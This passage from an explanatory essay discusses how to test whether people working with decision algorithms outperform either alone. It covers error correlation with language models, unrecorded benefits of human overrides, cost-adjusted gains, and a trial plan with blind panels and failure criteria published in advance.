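where c is the largest covariance the two errors might have, m is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that she is sure of, and R is the share of the variation in the truth that her own forecasts explain. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together.) If m is 0.5 and her forecasts explain 20 per cent of the variation, c can be anything below 0.4. If they explain 80 per cent, c has to be below 0.1. The better she is, the less shared error she can afford.

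Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. It was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 for predictions of the results of social science experiments. They tried to lower the correlation by changing the model's instructions, for example by telling it to look for what others had missed. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and task.

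In that one case, the researchers had told the model to argue against the obvious answer about the social science experiments. The model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The gain is small, but it shows that a less accurate model can lead to a better combined forecast. An agency that buys whichever program scores highest alone may therefore miss the one that works best with its staff.

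Another approach is to train a program to add information that an existing recommendation lacks. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a text such as a radiology report and list only the findings that would improve on the recommendation. Because the training reward depends on recorded outcomes, the model can't learn that a recorded outcome was the wrong objective.

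### When the score leaves something out

Every result so far takes the score as given. If the score is incomplete, a trial can suffer from omitted-payoff bias, just as a study of bail judges can.

The problem is worst when the algorithm is an optimiser. If an evaluator scores the county board on cost alone, the board can only match the algorithm by accepting the cheapest plan or do worse by choosing another. The evaluator could therefore never find complementarity, and would count the board's plan without site A as a mistake of 50 units.

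When an algorithm makes predictions, a person can beat it on its own score, but a test based on that score can still be misleading. Suppose officials make 100 decisions with an algorithm's help and override it in 20. Fifteen overrides lower the recorded score by 1 each and five raise it by 1 each, a net loss of 10. But 12 of the 20 also improve something that nobody records, such as the stability of a child's schooling, by 2 units each, a total gain of 24.

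An evaluator using a standard test would see only the loss of 10 and conclude that the officials should stop overriding. If one unit of the unrecorded good is worth v recorded units, the true effect is 24v − 10. The overrides are worthwhile only if v is more than 10/24, or about 0.42.

This calculation doesn't show that the officials were right, because it assumes that the other eight overrides did no unrecorded harm. If three of them each reduced the unrecorded good by 2 units, the gain would fall to 18 and the threshold would rise to 0.56. An evaluator therefore has to look for unrecorded harms as carefully as for unrecorded benefits.

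The total also mixes useful overrides with useless ones. Suppose that, of the 12 that helped the child's schooling, eight lowered the recorded score and four raised it, for a net loss of 4. The remaining loss of 6 then comes from the eight overrides that did not help schooling. If the agency could stop those, the threshold would fall to 4/24, or about 0.17. Asking which overrides to keep is therefore more useful than asking whether to allow any.

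### The size and cost of the gain

Ferrario and colleagues have broader objections to using complementarity as the standard of success. It is a relative measure, so a person and an algorithm that both perform poorly can achieve it by performing slightly better together. The combination can also do better on average but worse for some group of people. And the result is known only afterwards, so an official can't use it to decide whether to follow the algorithm in the case in front of her.

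Complementarity is also impossible if an algorithm makes no errors at a task, because no team can do better. A person who simply accepts the algorithm's answers is still using a reliable procedure.

The definition also ignores how large the gain is and what it costs. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost:

net gain = reduction in error − k × cost,

where the reduction is measured against the better of the two alone and k is the smallest improvement that the institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose that the better of the two makes 10 errors in 100 cases and the combination makes 9, but an official spends six extra minutes on each case. The agency is spending ten hours to prevent one error. This is easily worth it if the error is a wrongful removal of a child, and probably not if it is a misfiled form.

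They would treat past complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside evidence such as staff training and monitoring. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal target. Their points about size and cost are hard to dispute. But the more kinds of evidence an agency can cite, the easier it is to find some that look good, and good training records don't make up for worse decisions. An agency using this approach should say beforehand how much each kind of evidence will count.

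### A plan for the trial

A fair trial starts with a pilot. People recognize some objectives only when they see real proposals, so the agency should run the system for a few weeks and collect people's reasons for departing from its proposals before settling the list of outcomes. It should choose these outcomes with stakeholders, including people who will bear the consequences, and ask each of them how much of the recorded score they would give up for a one-unit improvement in each of the other outcomes.

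The answers give a range for v. In the example with 20 overrides, a range from 0.6 to 1 would favour the officials, and a range from 0.1 to 0.3 would count against them. If the range runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the trial can't settle the matter, because people disagree about values, not about what happened. Whoever is accountable to the public for the decision should then make it.

The agency then compares people alone, the algorithm alone and both together on similar cases. Randomly assigning whole offices is better than assigning single cases, because an official who has used the scores may apply what she learned from them when she works without them. Where nobody would let an algorithm decide alone, as with jail, the analyst can use past decisions to estimate how it would perform alone, as the study of bail judges did. Staff should first practice on cases with known outcomes, and the analyst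 should report early and late results separately to see whether staff are learning.

If the analyst compares the combination with whichever scored higher alone in the trial, people or the algorithm, the combination looks worse than it is, because the higher score is partly luck. She can avoid this by using half the cases to find out which is better alone and the other half to compare it with the combination.

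For outcomes that nobody can measure, the agency can use a blind panel. For each override, the panel sees the case file and both the algorithm's and the official's decisions, in random order and in the same format. The panel doesn't know who made which decision or how the case turned out, and says which decision it would defend. If the panel chose by coin toss in 20 overrides, it would have about a 25% chance of favouring the officials at least 12 times, but only about a 2% chance of favouring them at least 15 times. So 12 out of 20 is weak evidence in the officials' favour, and 15 is fairly strong.

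A panel made up entirely of retired judges may share the habits of the judges in the trial, so the panel should include people from the groups affected. The file may also omit something the official saw. Researchers can add her recorded reason, along with an equal amount of text supporting the algorithm's decision, so that length doesn't reveal which decision was the algorithm's.

Part of this test relies on repeated decisions, so it won't work for a single large one, such as where a county builds its wind farms. The county can still randomly assign residents to small groups, give some groups the cheapest plan and others several alternatives, and have a panel compare their choices without knowing which groups saw what. Finding out whether alternatives lead to better decisions in practice will require studying many counties and will take years.

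For plans, the trial should also follow what happens after the vote. Boston's timetable would have scored well on paper. The evaluator should record whether the public body adopts each plan, whether it is still in force one and three years later, and what it has achieved by then. Surveys have to begin before the change, which San Francisco's didn't. A plan can also last because opponents gave up, so the evaluator should consider survival only together with the other outcomes.

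Finally, the evaluator checks the officials' reasons. If an official released a defendant because of a hospital appointment on the court date, the evaluator can check whether there was one. The evaluator should also look for such appointments in cases where the official followed the algorithm. If she cites hospital appointments for some defendants and ignores them for others, the appointment probably wasn't her real reason.

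Predictions are harder to check, because acting on them can remove the evidence. If the county avoids site A, it will never learn whether the residents would have blocked construction. But it can look at similar places where a developer went ahead despite the same warnings. If opponents stopped two projects out of 20, the board's belief that the risk is above 10 per cent looks doubtful, though 20 projects are too few to be sure.

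### What would count as failure

A sceptic could object that this approach is unfalsifiable, because officials who do worse than the algorithm can always name an unmodelled factor afterwards. The example with 20 overrides shows how easily an unrecorded gain can outweigh a recorded loss.

The worry is justified wherever the factor, its measure and its weight are left undecided until the results are in. The pilot and the agreed range for v are meant to settle them beforehand. If officials discover a new factor during the trial, the evaluator can record it and test it in the next trial, but it shouldn't change the result of this one. That will sometimes be unfair to an official who noticed something real, though the panel gives her some protection because it can respond to a consideration that nobody had listed.

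Before the trial starts, the agency should publish the results that would make it change course:

- People with the algorithm score below the algorithm alone, and the agreed goods don't make up the difference even at the highest weight any stakeholder gave. The agency should then restrict overrides.
- The panel prefers the officials' overrides no more often than chance would predict. The unmeasured benefits are then probably too small to justify a loss on the recorded score.
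- A stated reason often turns out to be false, or officials apply it to some people and not to others. They should lose the right to cite it, even if overrides as a whole did well.
- People do as well without the algorithm. The agency should then stop paying for it.
- Plans chosen from several alternatives are no more likely to be adopted, or to last, than single recommendations, and the panel likes them no better. The extra searching and meetings have then gained nothing.

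A small trial may meet none of these conditions and still show no benefit. This is quite likely with only 20 overrides, so the agency should also decide in advance how many overrides it needs and how long it will wait for them. Otherwise officials who like the current arrangement can keep it by calling every disappointing result inconclusive.
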